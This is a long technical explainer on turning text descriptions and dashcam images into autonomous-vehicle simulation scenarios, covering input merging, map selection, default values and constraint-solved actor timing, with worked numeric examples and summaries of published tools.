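| Field | Text reading | Image reading | Which wins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and time | Cloudy, daytime | No value | Text | Cloudy, daytime |
| Road type | Intersection | No value | Text | Intersection |
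| Traffic light | Green | Red | Text | Green |
| Number of lanes | 5 | 5 | Image | 5 |
| Orange car's behaviour | Go forward | No value | Text | Go forward |
| Orange car's position | Front | Front, lane index 2 | Image | Front, lane index 2 |

Alice wrote that the light in the ego vehicle's direction is green, so the rule settles this conflict correctly.

If both readings have an actor at the same position, the program treats them as one actor and combines their entries. If only one reading has the actor, the program checks that it doesn't overlap another and then adds it.

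The descriptions are short, so most actors come from the image alone and their behaviour is unspecified. With the default values, a parked car that Alice didn't mention could start moving.

Matching cars by location also limits how far the image can override the text on position. The image can add a lane index to "front", but it can't correct the lane of a car that the text puts in a different one, because the two entries wouldn't match and the program would treat them as two cars.

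### Two cars that fit one description

The program can also match a description to the wrong car. Suppose the photograph shows a white car between the ego vehicle and the orange car, all three in the middle lane, and Alice adds that the orange car is standing still.

The text reading now has one stationary car in front of the ego vehicle, and the image reading has two cars that fit that description. The grammar has no field for colour or distance, so neither reading identifies the orange one. If the program picks the nearer car, which is white, that car stands still and the orange car drives on at a random speed. The ego vehicle then has a stationary car directly ahead, but Alice wanted a moving car there with a stationary one beyond it.

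Extraction accuracy would hardly change, because both versions have one stationary and one moving car with lane index 2. At most two nodes differ, and none differ if both specifications list the stationary car first.

*LangDriveCTRL* (2025) edits recorded driving scenes from written instructions. To find the object a user means, its vision-language model uses each object's appearance and a description of its motion calculated from its path, as well as its coordinates and lane. A single photograph doesn't show motion, but colour would be enough to find the orange car. TrafficComposer would only have to keep the colour from Alice's text until the merge was finished.

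### How a missed lane line adds a car

A mistake in counting lanes can turn one car into two. Suppose that the language model has correctly placed Alice's other two cars in the lanes on either side of the ego vehicle, but the lane detector misses the line just to the ego vehicle's left. As in the earlier example of a missed line, the image reading puts the left-hand car in the ego vehicle's lane. It also has only four lanes. The merge then proceeds as follows:

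1. The text has five lanes and the image four. The image has priority, so the road gets four.
2. The orange car in the text matches a car directly ahead in the image.
3. The text's left-hand car has no counterpart in the image. Its place is free, so the program adds it.
4. The image's second car directly ahead has no counterpart in the text, so the program keeps that one too.

The photograph shows three cars, but the merged specification has four. About 14 of its nodes are wrong: the number of lanes, four lane indices and the nine nodes of the extra car. In Alice's 60-node specification, these errors lower extraction accuracy to about 77%.

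Alice's own lane count was correct and could have exposed the mistake. The fixed rule discards it without treating the disagreement as a warning.

### What each input contributes

The test in which Tu and colleagues withheld one input measures how much merging adds. The last column is again based on an assumed count of about 110 nodes per specification.

| Input | Extraction accuracy | Margin of error | Wrong nodes per scenario |
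|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.2% | ±1.1 | 23 |
| Image only | 51.8% | ±0.0 | 53 |
| Both | 97.0% | ±1.2 | 3 |

The image-only figure of 51.8% is low by design because the correct specifications include behaviour, which a still image can't show. The two vision models also don't determine the weather, time of day or road type, although a person could often see all three in the photograph. The figure therefore measures what these models extract, and an image may contain considerably more.

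Motion explains only part of the shortfall. Behaviour takes up two of an actor's 11 nodes, so leaving it out for every vehicle and pedestrian would account for at most about 16 percentage points. Leaving out weather, time and road type would account for about five more. Tu and colleagues don't break down the remaining 25-plus points. Some may come from position fields that the image reading doesn't fill in as the grammar requires.

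A poor enough image reading can cancel the benefit of adding an image. In the experiment that removed detected actors, accuracy fell to 78.7% at a removal rate of 9%, slightly below the figure for text alone.

### What fixed priorities cost

Fixed priorities are predictable. A tester who knows the rules can tell whether the text or the image produced a value, and which one to change if the value is wrong.

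They also let a tester change a photograph's conditions with text. If Alice has a picture of a junction by day and wants the same traffic at night, she can write "nighttime", and the text overrides the picture. But if she reuses an old description and forgets to change "green", the program keeps the green light even if the photograph clearly shows a red one. The program can't distinguish the deliberate change from the mistake, because in both cases the text and the image disagree.

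Zhou and colleagues credit TrafficComposer with a consistency across inputs that earlier single-input tools lacked. The 120 scenes hardly test this, however, because each description belongs with its image and the two probably seldom contradict each other. The 97.0% result shows that the inputs complement each other well, but it is little evidence of whether TrafficComposer follows the right one when they conflict.

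The same approach can settle conflicts between several readings of one image. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding et al., 2025) turns American crash reports and their diagrams into scenarios. A multimodal model examines each diagram several times, looking separately at the roads, lanes, vehicle locations and vehicle movements. If the results disagree, the road reading overrides the lane reading on road layout, and the lane reading overrides the location reading on lanes. This priority seems sensible because each detail comes from the step that concentrated on it, but an early mistake about the road still overrides later evidence against it.

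### One model for both inputs

A multimodal model that receives the text and the image together needs no separate merging program. GPT-4o, used this way, was less accurate than TrafficComposer, and there is no published rule for which input it follows when the text and image conflict.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on questions about images, adding a text that supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. The researchers looked at cases where a model gave different answers from the text alone and from the image alone. On ordinary photographs, GPT-4o followed the wrong text in 27% of the cases where it followed either the text or the image. Claude Sonnet did so in about 10%, and the smallest LLaVA-NeXT model in 86%.

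When Deng and colleagues told one Qwen model to focus on the image instead of the text, its preference for the text fell only from 16.8% to 14.2%. A developer who wants the lanes to come from the image therefore can't rely on an instruction alone. Putting the text before the image in the prompt strengthened the preference for text.

By contrast, *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that several other models favoured the image, even when asked to report what the caption said.

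A single model can also change sides. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, blurred images and replaced words in texts to see how four small open models would respond. The models shifted gradually towards whichever input was clearer, and a simple formula predicted most of the variation:

```
s = wT × eT + wV × eV + p
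```

Here s is the model's preference between the two answers in log-odds, positive for the text's answer and negative for the image's. The terms eT and eV are the evidence from the text and the image alone, and eV is normally negative because the image supports the other answer. The weights wT and wV measure how much each input counts, and p is the model's preference before it receives either input.

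One of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, gave text about two-thirds of the weight it gave images. But on photographs of real-world scenes, the text's evidence was on average 2.88 times as strong as the image's, because the text stated an answer that the model would otherwise have to work out from the picture. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.94, so the model usually followed the text. On scanned documents the product was 0.95, so the model slightly favored the image.

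In Alice's case, a multimodal model might take the number of lanes from her photograph when the picture is sharp and from her text when the picture is blurred. That may be better than a fixed rule when one input is unreliable, but it is harder to check because the model doesn't record which input it used.

*Mixed Signals* (2025) argues that a model should ideally report a discrepancy between the text and the image instead of choosing one of them. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* gives some evidence that this is possible, because its tests of the models' internal layers could detect whether the image and caption agreed. A scenario tool could have the model list the conflicts alongside the specification, but the list would omit any that the model misread as agreement.

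A tool can also avoid the problem by taking one input at a time. *ScenarioControl* (2026), a model trained to generate roads and traffic directly, accepts a text prompt or an image. It leaves weather and drivers' intentions to future work, so it wouldn't yet cover several of the details that TrafficComposer takes from text.

### Sketches instead of photographs

*Talk2Traffic* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lets a user who has no photograph of a scene sketch it instead. The system also accepts text and speech. A multimodal model turns these inputs into a structured description, and a second step converts the description into Scenic code with the help of retrieved examples. The user can then correct the result in ordinary language. Published examples of these corrections include changes to the road layout, a car's behaviour, and the weather and time.

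A sketch has some advantages over a dashcam frame. Alice could draw the road from above, which would let her include a car behind the ego vehicle, and she could leave out everything that doesn't matter to the test. The sketch would also show her intended positions with no camera angle to correct for.

The model still has to read the drawing correctly. Sheng and colleagues give only qualitative evidence that their system handles different kinds of input, which doesn't show how often a sketched car ends up in the correct lane. Li and colleagues tested lane counting on computer-drawn road layouts, which are much cleaner than a hand sketch. On single roads, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash counted the lanes in both directions correctly at most 10% of the time. Breaking the drawing into smaller pieces raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 4% to 36%, but on simple intersections it lowered Claude's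 from 48% to 37%. Newer models probably do better, but it would be safer for Alice to write the number of lanes beside her sketch.

### Conflicts to check by hand

A tester doesn't need to review every field, but the merging program should record each value that it overrules. These disagreements are the most likely to change the test:

- **The lane counts differ.** One missed line can shift several cars, so the tester should compare the detected lines with the photograph before looking at anything else.
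- **A described actor has several possible matches.** The tester should choose the car, especially if the text gives it an unusual behaviour such as standing still.
- **Two similar actors are in neighbouring lanes, and each appears in only one reading.** They may well be the same car.
- **The text and image show different lights, weather or times of day.** Only the person who wrote the request knows whether the difference is deliberate.

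Conflicts in the ego vehicle's lane should come first, since an extra or missing car there most directly affects what the driving system must do.

Software can do some of this checking. In *AGENTS-LLM* (2025), a system that modifies traffic scenarios on request, a language model writes questions about whether the result follows the user's instructions. A vision-language model answers them from a top-down picture of the scenario, and the system uses the feedback to try again. The answers depend on the model reading the picture correctly, which Li and colleagues' results suggest is hard even with clean drawings.

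A simple count may work better for duplicate cars. In the example with the missed lane line, the detector drew boxes around three cars, but the merged specification had four. Unless Alice had described a car outside the camera's view, the program could flag the mismatch without identifying which car was the duplicate.

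## Placing the scenario on a road map and building it in the simulator

Even a correct specification of Alice's scene contains no coordinates. It gives the orange car a lane index and the word "front", but a simulator can only create a car at an exact point on a particular map. A program called a converter has to choose the map and the point. TrafficComposer's 97.0% figure doesn't cover this step.

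### From fields to coordinates

TrafficComposer's converter first searches the simulator's maps for a stretch of road with the right type, number of lanes and signals. It puts the ego vehicle in the lane with the matching index and gives it a destination that suits its behaviour. Then it places the other actors using their lane indices and their positions relative to the ego vehicle. Finally, it sets the weather and time through the simulator's programming interface.

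Tu and colleagues print part of a converted scene for LGSVL, a simulator that its developers had already discontinued:

| Specification | Simulator script |
|---|---|
| Daytime | 12:00 |
| Clear weather | Rain 0, snow 0, wetness 0 |
| Ego vehicle in lane index 2, before an intersection | Lane 221, position 5 |
| Ego vehicle goes forward | Destination: lane 221, position 110 |

The positions are probably measured in metres along the lane. None of the numbers in the right-hand column come from the specification, so the converter had to supply them.

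Even the lane index has to be converted. OpenDRIVE, the road-map standard that CARLA uses, numbers lanes outwards from a reference line, with negative numbers on its right. If that line runs along the left edge of Alice's one-way road, lane index 2 becomes lane −3. If a shoulder lies between the line and the first traffic lane, the same lane becomes −4. A converter that doesn't count the shoulder puts every car one lane too far left.

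### When no map has the road

*TARGET* tried to build scenes in CARLA for 98 traffic rules. CARLA could support only 54 of them, even after *TARGET* added traffic signs and railway tracks to its maps. Without these additions, it supported fewer than half as many. The language model had interpreted 90 of the rules without error, so missing roads and objects ruled out many more scenes than the model's errors did.

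TARGET keeps only the stretches of road that have the required type, markings and signs. Among these it looks for a route the ego vehicle could follow, and then for nearby routes that suit the other actors. If no combination works, it reports that it can't generate the scenario on that map. The 54 rules produced 217 scenes on eight maps, so each rule fitted about half of the maps on average.

When no road on the map matches the scenario, it is better for the converter to report a failure than to substitute another road without saying so. Tu and colleagues ran driving systems in all 120 of their scenes, so their converter must have found a road for each one, but they don't report how closely those roads matched. The search criteria they describe don't include curvature, so Alice's orange car could end up around a bend, where the ego vehicle can't see it until late.

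*Txt2Sce* picks a road at random from those that pass its filter, so converting the same crash report twice can produce scenarios on different roads.

### Choosing a road that suits the actors

Ruan, Tsui and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Scene Generation from Natural Language Description for Autonomous Vehicles*, plan the actors before settling on a road. They first turn CARLA's maps into a graph that records each road's lanes, signals and objects, and which roads connect to it. For each request, the system then works as follows:

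1. A language model lists the signals, objects and actors that the request calls for.
2. The model writes search conditions, and a program retrieves every road that meets them.
3. The model plans each actor's type, position and action.
4. The program gives each retrieved road a point for every condition in the plan that it satisfies. The road with the most points wins, and the program breaks ties at random.

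In an example from the paper's supplement, the ego vehicle and a car ahead of it are turning right, a pedestrian is crossing from the shoulder, and another car is turning left from the road on the ego vehicle's left. The car turning left will leave the junction straight ahead of the ego vehicle, so there must be a road there. The program also checks for a right turn, a shoulder, a road on the left and room for two cars. One of the five candidate roads meets all five conditions, and the others meet three each.

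To test the ranking, Ruan and colleagues built scenes from ten requests, five times each, and judged each scene as correct or incorrect. The share of correct scenes rose from 56% when they chose randomly among the retrieved roads to 80% when they used the ranking. They kept the search conditions and the plans for the actors the same, so the gain of 12 scenes out of 50 came from choosing better roads. The test is small, but it isolates the effect of road selection better than any other published result covered here.

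In a separate test with eight kinds of scene, accuracy again averaged 80%, but it was only 40% for scenes with a pedestrian hazard, which depend on precise timing.

The method can still choose a poor road for Alice. It treats the number of lanes as a minimum, so a six-lane road passes when she asks for five, even though it has no middle lane. The highest-scoring road may also fail some conditions. A tester should therefore see the score and the failed conditions as well as the chosen road.

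Ranking also can't find a road that isn't on the maps. For example, Ruan and colleagues note that CARLA's built-in maps have no junction that allows every direction of travel and lacks both traffic lights and stop signs.

### Distances, spawn points and missing objects

The specification puts the orange car "in front", and the converter has to turn that into a distance in metres. Tu and colleagues don't publish the distance they use. The Scenic version of Alice's scene puts the car 15 to 25 metres ahead, and a reviewer can see that range in the code and change it.

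The ego vehicle also needs enough road to reach the speed at which the test makes sense. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity controllable road network generation for virtual testing of autonomous driving*, calculate the length of an approach road from the distance needed to change speed and the distance covered during the test itself:

```
length = (v1² − v0²) / (2a) + v1 × t
```

Here v0 is the starting speed, v1 the test speed, a the acceleration and t the duration of the test. Starting from rest and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs about 45 metres to reach 30 miles per hour. A five-second test at that speed covers another 67 metres, for a total of 112 metres. In Tu and colleagues' printed example, the start and destination are only 105 metres apart, if the positions are in metres, and the ego vehicle also has to stop. TARGET leaves room by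 starting the ego vehicle one stretch of road earlier.

A scene can also fail at a spawn point, the place where the simulator creates an actor. In TARGET's tests, 90% of the scenes ran normally. Another 7% stopped with an error because an actor's starting position overlapped something already on the map, so the simulator didn't create the actor and the next command had no car to control. The remaining 3% stopped because CARLA supplied wrong coordinates and vehicles started below the ground. Both errors are easy to notice because the run stops. If a converter skipped the blocked car and continued, Alice could get an empty lane without any warning.

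An unoccupied spawn point can still be unrealistic. Fuzzing programs, which randomly alter starting scenarios to find failures, sometimes put pedestrians on motorways. When Tu and colleagues fuzzed the driving system Autoware, they attributed 4.4% of the failures they found to abnormal spawn points.

Some words have no good equivalent in the simulator. CARLA represents fog density as a number, and TARGET always sets it to 0.5 for "foggy", whatever kind of fog the writer meant. On some maps, a "wet" road looked more like a road in shadow. CARLA's map data also labelled most broken lane lines as solid, so a search for a solid line could return a road where changing lanes was allowed.

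Students watched 75 of TARGET's scenes and compared them with the traffic rules. No student chose either of the two "not match" ratings for 50 of the scenes, and they judged 23 to match completely. The researchers traced the mismatches in the scenes with weaker ratings to the simulator's poor weather effects and wrong line labels.

Txt2Sce had better results in a test of conversion alone. Its developers corrected by hand the errors the language model made in reading the text, then built 33 scenes. All 33 ran, and 31 matched their crash reports. The two mismatches were in the timing of other vehicles' movements after the start. However, three of the developers judged the matches, and the default weather was sunny, so poor rain or fog effects could hardly have lowered the score.

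### How a default value can decide the result

When a detail is missing, the converter inserts a default. TrafficComposer and Txt2Sce fill the same gaps differently:

| Missing detail | TrafficComposer | Txt2Sce |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | A value from a preset list | Sunny |
| Position or lane | Any free place that doesn't overlap another actor | Leftmost lane, unless a manoeuvre requires another |
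| Speed | Random, from 0 to 30 miles per hour | 6 metres per second for a car, 3 for a bicycle |
| Traffic light | No default, because the tool expects the inputs to supply it | Off |

Alice's sentence "There is an orange car in front of the ego vehicle" leaves both the distance and the speed open. Suppose that the ego vehicle is already travelling at 30 miles per hour, the driving system takes one second to react, and it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The orange car keeps a constant speed. To avoid a collision by braking, the ego vehicle needs a gap of at least:

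```
gap = c × 1 + c² / (2 × 6)
```

Here c is the closing speed, the difference between the two cars' speeds in metres per second. If the orange car is moving at 25 miles per hour, c is 2.2 and the ego vehicle needs less than 3 metres. At 5 miles per hour, c is 11.2 and it needs almost 22 metres. With a starting gap of 15 metres, the ego vehicle avoids a collision only in the first case, although both cases fit Alice's sentence.

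The table shows how often a speed chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 30 miles per hour would lead to a collision.

| Starting gap | Collision if the orange car is slower than | Share of random speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 21.5 mph | 72% |
| 10 m | 15.5 mph | 52% |
| 15 m | 10.5 mph | 35% |
| 20 m | 6.3 mph | 21% |
| 25 m | 2.4 mph | 8% |
| 30 m | No collision at any speed | 0% |

These collisions would reveal little about the driving system, because even perfect braking within the assumed limits could not prevent them. If the ego vehicle started from rest instead, it would have more time to respond, and most of the collisions would probably not happen.

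Simulations show a similar effect. The supplement to *Traffic Scene Generation from Natural Language Description for Autonomous Vehicles* compares easy and hard versions of three kinds of scene, such as another vehicle running a red light. The versions differ in settings such as the other vehicles' speed and the timing of the threat. Across 100 runs of each kind, the average collision rate was 29% for the easy versions and 72% for the hard ones.

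### Fetching or generating a road

If no built-in map fits, a tool can import a real road. *PlannerForge* turns a request for, say, a Munich intersection with light traffic into a query to OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, and fills the road with simulated traffic. The user then picks one of the simulated cars as the ego vehicle. This gives Alice a real junction, but the traffic simulation determines which cars surround her.

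*TRACE* (2026) rebuilds crashes on a map of the actual crash site, which it retrieves from OpenStreetMap. CARLA's conversion tool removes any hills from the map. TRACE then compares the distances between five locations before and after conversion, and excludes the crash report if they differ. This check catches distorted maps but can't confirm that every lane is present. Developers can also rebuild a road from dashcam video.

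A language model can instead write the road itself. In OmniTester, Lu and colleagues have it list the junctions and the roads between them, and the traffic simulator SUMO turns the list into a network. *SG-CADVLM* also generates roads, from crash reports and their diagrams, and changes how the model chooses each word. It calculates the model's raw score for a word with and without the crash report, then combines them:

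```
score = (1 + α) × score with report − α × score without report
```

With α set to 0.7, this favours words that the report makes more likely. Suppose the model scores "two" lanes at 2.0 and "three" at 1.8 with the report, but 1.0 and 2.0 without it. If these are the only options, the combined scores of 2.7 and about 1.7 raise the probability of "two" from 55% to 74%.

The researchers compared five ways of obtaining roads for 109 American crashes, using road networks they had drawn by hand from the crash diagrams as the correct answers.

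| Source of the road | Error in number of junctions | Error in number of lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar road in a Nanjing map | 49.5% | 31.2% |
| Ready-made templates | 22.0% | 36.7% |
| OmniTester | 23.9% | 39.4% |
| Text2Scenario, on existing CARLA maps | 18.3% | 29.4% |
| SG-CADVLM | 6.4% | 23.9% |

The first row reports a difficult test of map search, since a Chinese city may have few roads that resemble the American crash sites. SG-CADVLM had a large advantage on junctions, but its lane counts were still off by about a quarter on average. Between 77.5% and 82.6% of its scenarios ran without manual correction, depending on the model.

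Other generators make sound roads but don't take a description like Alice's. *RoadGen* (2024) joins adjustable road pieces, and more than 92% of its sampled roads compiled. The failures came from U-shaped pieces with overly tight curves. *RoadWeaver* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates a skeleton of main roads, grows side streets from it and then adds the lanes. All 100 of its test maps loaded in a simulator, and the simulator's route planner found a path for 98.7% of 1,000 trips. Lane ends that should meet were 0.24 metres apart on average, compared with more than 4 metres for earlier methods. The user can control the network's style and density but can't ask for five lanes and a green light.

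Zhu and colleagues generate road networks at a difficulty the developer chooses, measured by the number of points where paths merge, split or cross. They generated 4,500 networks at 15 levels from map data for the Chinese city of Xi'an. The road shapes differed from the values expected from real data by less than 1.5% on average, and a test covered the same number of road features in 32.4% less distance. The method suits a developer who wants progressively harder roads more than one who has a particular scene in mind.

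It makes sense for Alice to search the existing maps first and generate a road only if the search fails, because a generated road can be invalid as well as wrong.

### What to check before the run

Most of these checks need only the simulator's own data and a view of the scene from above:

- Count the lanes in the ego vehicle's direction, and look for bends or oncoming traffic that the description doesn't mention.
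- Compare the actors in the simulator with the specification. Alice should have three other cars and two pedestrians.
- Measure the distance from the ego vehicle to each actor, and confirm each actor's lane from its coordinates.
- List every default value, including the random speeds, and save them so that the test can be repeated.
- Calculate whether the ego vehicle could avoid a collision from its starting position.
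- Follow the ego vehicle's route to its destination. It should pass through the junction and leave enough room to reach the test speed.
- Check that the traffic light will still be green when the ego vehicle arrives, since a simulated light may change on a timer.
- Look at the first image from the ego vehicle's camera for the weather, the lane markings and the colour of the orange car.

A short trial run can reveal vehicles that fall through the road or parked cars that drive off. Before fuzzing, Tu and colleagues ran the driving system briefly in each sampled scene and replaced any scene that immediately led to a crash or traffic violation. This removes impossible starting positions but can also discard a real failure of the driving system, so a tester should find out why a scene failed before replacing it.

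## Making actors behave as described

Once the vehicles are at their starting points, the simulator has to move them. TrafficComposer's grammar describes an actor's motion with a label such as "turn left", which isn't enough to define a test. Suppose Alice adds a car that turns left across the ego vehicle's path. The label is correct whether the car turns when the ego vehicle is 100 metres away or 20 metres away, but the driving system hardly has to react in the first case and has to brake hard in the second.

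A full description needs a trigger condition, the actor's position at that moment and the point where the manoeuvre ends. It also needs a rule for what the actor does if the ego vehicle drives differently from what the developer expected. For a car that approaches as if to turn left and then gives way, Alice might write:

| Detail | Alice's choice |
|---|---|
| Trigger condition | The ego vehicle is 15 metres from the point where the two paths cross |
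| Other car at that moment | 10 metres from the same point |
| Manoeuvre | Brake to a stop 4 metres before the point |
| Response to the ego vehicle | Slow down or speed up beforehand, so that both distances hold at once |

### When the ego vehicle drives slower than planned

The simplest way to arrange an encounter is to script it in advance. Suppose the ego vehicle starts 75 metres from the crossing point and the script assumes that it drives at 15 metres per second. The developer has the other car cross after five seconds, just as the ego vehicle arrives. But the driving system chooses to drive at 12 metres per second:

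```
planned: 15 m/s × 5 s = 75 m
actual:  12 m/s × 5 s = 60 m
```

When the other car crosses, the ego vehicle is still 15 metres and 1.25 seconds away from the crossing point, so the scripted near-collision becomes a much easier encounter. The error grows by 3 metres every second, so it is worse in longer scenarios.

This script is open loop, because the other car follows a fixed plan whatever the ego vehicle does. In a closed-loop scenario, the actors adjust to the ego vehicle.

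A single trigger is sometimes enough to make an actor respond to the ego vehicle as described. In the Scenic version of Alice's scene, the orange car brakes once the ego vehicle is less than 12 metres away, which works at any speed as long as the ego vehicle gets that close. The car that gives way is harder to control because two vehicles have to be in particular places at the same time. If it reacts only when the ego vehicle reaches the 15-metre mark, it may already have driven through the crossing point, so it has to adjust its speed before then.

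### Solving for the motion

Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, developed a method for such encounters at the automated-driving company Waabi. GPT-5 translates the description into conditions, and a separate program called Z3 finds speeds and positions that satisfy them. Z3 is a solver, which searches for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic statements true. The method has four steps:

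1. GPT-5 reads the description and a detailed road map, identifies the actors and chooses a route for each. A program turns each route into a smooth path along the lane centres and marks useful places on it, such as the stop line and the point where two paths cross.
2. GPT-5 writes the conditions, or constraints, first as pseudocode and then as Python. An example would be that one car must be 10 metres from the intersection and 5 metres ahead of another at some moment.
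3. Z3 finds each actor's starting position, speeds and accelerations, and how long each phase of its motion lasts.
4. The simulation starts. At regular intervals, the program adds the ego vehicle's actual position and speed to the constraints, and Z3 solves the problem again from there.

Because each path is fixed, a single number gives an actor's position: how far along the path it is. Rong and colleagues divide the motion into pieces, each with a constant acceleration, and describe it with a piecewise polynomial. In piece k, which starts at time T, the position at time t is:

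```
p_k(t) = p_(k−1)(T) + v_k (t − T) + ½ a_k (t − T)²
```

The first term is the position at the end of the previous piece, or the starting position for the first piece. For each piece, v_k is the speed at the start and a_k is the acceleration.

Suppose Alice's car starts 42 metres from the crossing point and the ego vehicle 75 metres from it, as before. If the ego vehicle drives at 15 metres per second, it reaches the 15-metre mark after four seconds. The first two rows of the table show one plan that fits. But after one second, the ego vehicle turns out to be driving at 12 metres per second. It has 48 metres left to its mark and needs four more seconds, so the trigger now comes at five seconds. The last two rows show a new plan.

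| Plan | Piece | Time | Speed at start | Acceleration | Distance along path at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Approach | 0 to 4 s | 8 m/s | 0 | 32 m |
| First | Stop | 4 to 5.5 s | 8 m/s | −5.3 m/s² | 38 m |
| Revised | Approach | 1 to 5 s | 8 m/s | −1 m/s² | 32 m |
| Revised | Stop | 5 to 8 s | 4 m/s | −1.3 m/s² | 38 m |

In both plans, the car is 10 metres from the crossing point at the trigger and stops 4 metres short of the crossing point. But it brakes hard in the first plan and rolls gently to a stop in the revised one, which looks much less dangerous to an approaching driving system. Alice's description allows both, so if she wants hard braking, she has to add the braking rate as a constraint, as some of Rong and colleagues' descriptions do. With that constraint, the car could slow to 4 metres per second, speed up again to 8, and brake at the trigger.

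The revised plan also depends on a guess that the ego vehicle will continue at 12 metres per second. Rong and colleagues found it helpful to constrain the ego vehicle's future motion, for example by ruling out reversing. If Z3 finds no solution, the program tries other tolerances and reports a failure if even the loosest one doesn't work. A tester should record which tolerance the program used, because a loose one could let the trigger come several metres early or late.

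GPT-5 takes minutes to write the constraints but only has to do so once. Z3 usually solves them in a fraction of a second, though hard cases can take several seconds. SoVAR already solved for paths for crash reports, but its paths stay fixed during the run.

### Eighty descriptions on one map

Rong and colleagues used 80 descriptions of encounters between the ego vehicle and one other vehicle where a driveway meets a road, 20 to develop the method and 60 to test it. The descriptions combine various routes with four kinds of interaction: the other vehicle brakes, gives way, goes first, or gives way and then goes. Half set the trigger by distance and half by time.

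For each description, the researchers wrote a program by hand to check whether the recorded run had the right route, interaction and trigger. They ran each program at two error tolerances. A car that turns at the wrong moment fails the check, even if the simulation looks convincing.

However, the descriptions are far more precise than Alice's original request. Each one gives the distances or times that define the trigger, and many also specify where the vehicle must stop. The results therefore measure how well GPT-5 translates exact instructions, not whether it can choose a sensible trigger when someone writes only "a car turns left". The wording also follows a pattern, so the test descriptions closely resemble the ones used for development.

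Rong and colleagues compared their method with ProSim, a traffic model trained on recorded driving. ProSim can't handle arbitrary descriptions, so they gave it waypoints from their own solver's plans. The plan controlled the vehicle for the first second. After that, the solver ran once per second and gave ProSim the position the vehicle should reach four seconds later.

ProSim still had a lower success rate. Its most common failure was poor timing, such as not accelerating fast enough to meet the ego vehicle at the crossing point. Because the plans came from the solver, this comparison measures how accurately ProSim carries out a plan, not how well it understands text.

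The researchers also varied the distances in one scenario, in which a left-turning vehicle stops for the ego vehicle. With a tolerance of 2 metres, the solver's method succeeded for every combination they tried. ProSim consistently failed when the ego vehicle had to be close to the crossing point at the trigger, even though the researchers did not require it to make the turning vehicle stop at the specified place. Those short distances matter because they leave the driving system the least time to react.

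The comparison between open and closed loop used only four scenarios. The researchers wrote the constraints by hand so that GPT-5's mistakes couldn't affect the result. Solving again during the run (closed loop) gave a 23% higher success rate than keeping the first plan (open loop), but the benefit came from only two scenarios. The researchers think the trigger in the other two didn't depend on what the ego vehicle did later. In one of these, closed loop did slightly worse because the solver sometimes failed.

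One of the scenarios has a car turn into a driveway when the ego vehicle is 50 metres behind it. In open loop, the car turned while the ego vehicle was still far away. In closed loop, the car waited, but the ego vehicle slowed down for it, which delayed the trigger further. A very cautious driving system could stop more than 50 metres away, and then the turn would never happen. A test needs a time limit for such cases, and the tester should record the run as "trigger not reached", not as a pass.

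The method has only been tried with one other actor on one map. Vehicles follow the lane centre exactly, so a car can't drift or swerve within its lane. The method also doesn't correct GPT-5's errors. If GPT-5 writes that a car must pass before the ego vehicle when the description says after, Z3 will find a solution that exactly satisfies the wrong constraint.

Rong and colleagues did not measure realism either, beyond making sure that the vehicles could physically move as planned. They had no recordings of the described encounters for comparison. Most realism measures also give higher scores to likely traffic, but testing often requires unlikely situations.

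### Models trained on recorded traffic

A learned traffic model moves vehicles based on patterns in recordings of real drives. It can control dozens of them without anyone writing a rule for each, but it is difficult to make it produce a particular behavior.

LCTGen, from Tan, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Language Conditioned Traffic Generation*, uses GPT-4 to turn a description into a row of eight whole numbers for each vehicle. If Alice's orange car is 15 metres ahead and moving at 8 metres per second, its row could be:

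```
[3, 0, 0, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4]
```

The numbers mean front right, less than 20 metres away, same direction and 7.5 to 10 metres per second, followed by "keep speed" for each of the next four seconds. There is no code for straight ahead, so a car straight ahead and a car in the lane to the right can have the same row. Each action is assigned to a particular second, so the row has no place for a trigger condition.

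A second model, trained on Waymo's recordings, turns the rows into starting positions and five seconds of motion. It produces the whole scene in one pass, so the scenario is open loop.

Twelve people rated how well LCTGen's scenes matched the text descriptions. The average was 3.86 out of 5 for 38 crash reports and 4.29 for 40 simpler descriptions, such as "most cars are driving fast". Two earlier models scored between 1.58 and 2.43, but one of them never received the text, so the size of the gap means little.

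To test realism, Tan and colleagues took the codes from recorded scenes and used LCTGen to rebuild the scenes from them. Its paths were about 1.3 metres from the real ones on average, compared with 6.3 metres without the codes. But 6.7% of its vehicles were involved in collisions, more than the 5.7% for one of the earlier models.

ProSim, presented in *Promptable Closed-loop Traffic Simulation* (2024), works in closed loop: it plans each vehicle's motion one second at a time, based on what the others have done. A user can prompt it with text, a label such as "accelerate" with a start and end time, a rough sketch of a route, or a destination. The table shows the average distance between the simulated vehicles and their recorded positions over eight seconds.

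| Prompt | Average error | Improvement over no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 m | |
| Text | 0.69 m | 27% |
| Action label | 0.67 m | 29% |
| Route sketch | 0.51 m | 46% |
| Destination | 0.39 m | 59% |

All the prompts describe what the vehicles did in the recording, so the error measures realism and obedience together, and the two can't conflict. The test therefore doesn't show how ProSim behaves when Alice asks for something the recorded driver didn't do. ProSim also can't yet handle instructions about complex interactions, such as one car overtaking another from the left.

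Without prompts, ProSim scored 0.718 on Waymo's benchmark for realistic traffic. The best model in the comparison scored 0.756, and vehicles that kept a constant velocity scored 0.399. This is separate evidence of ProSim's realism, but only for unprompted traffic.

Text also gave weaker control in *ECoSim*, in which Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) added controls to two existing traffic models. Sketches and codes learned from driving patterns reduced the error by about 65% in one model and by up to 83% in the other. Text reduced it less, which the researchers attribute to words giving less information about exact positions.

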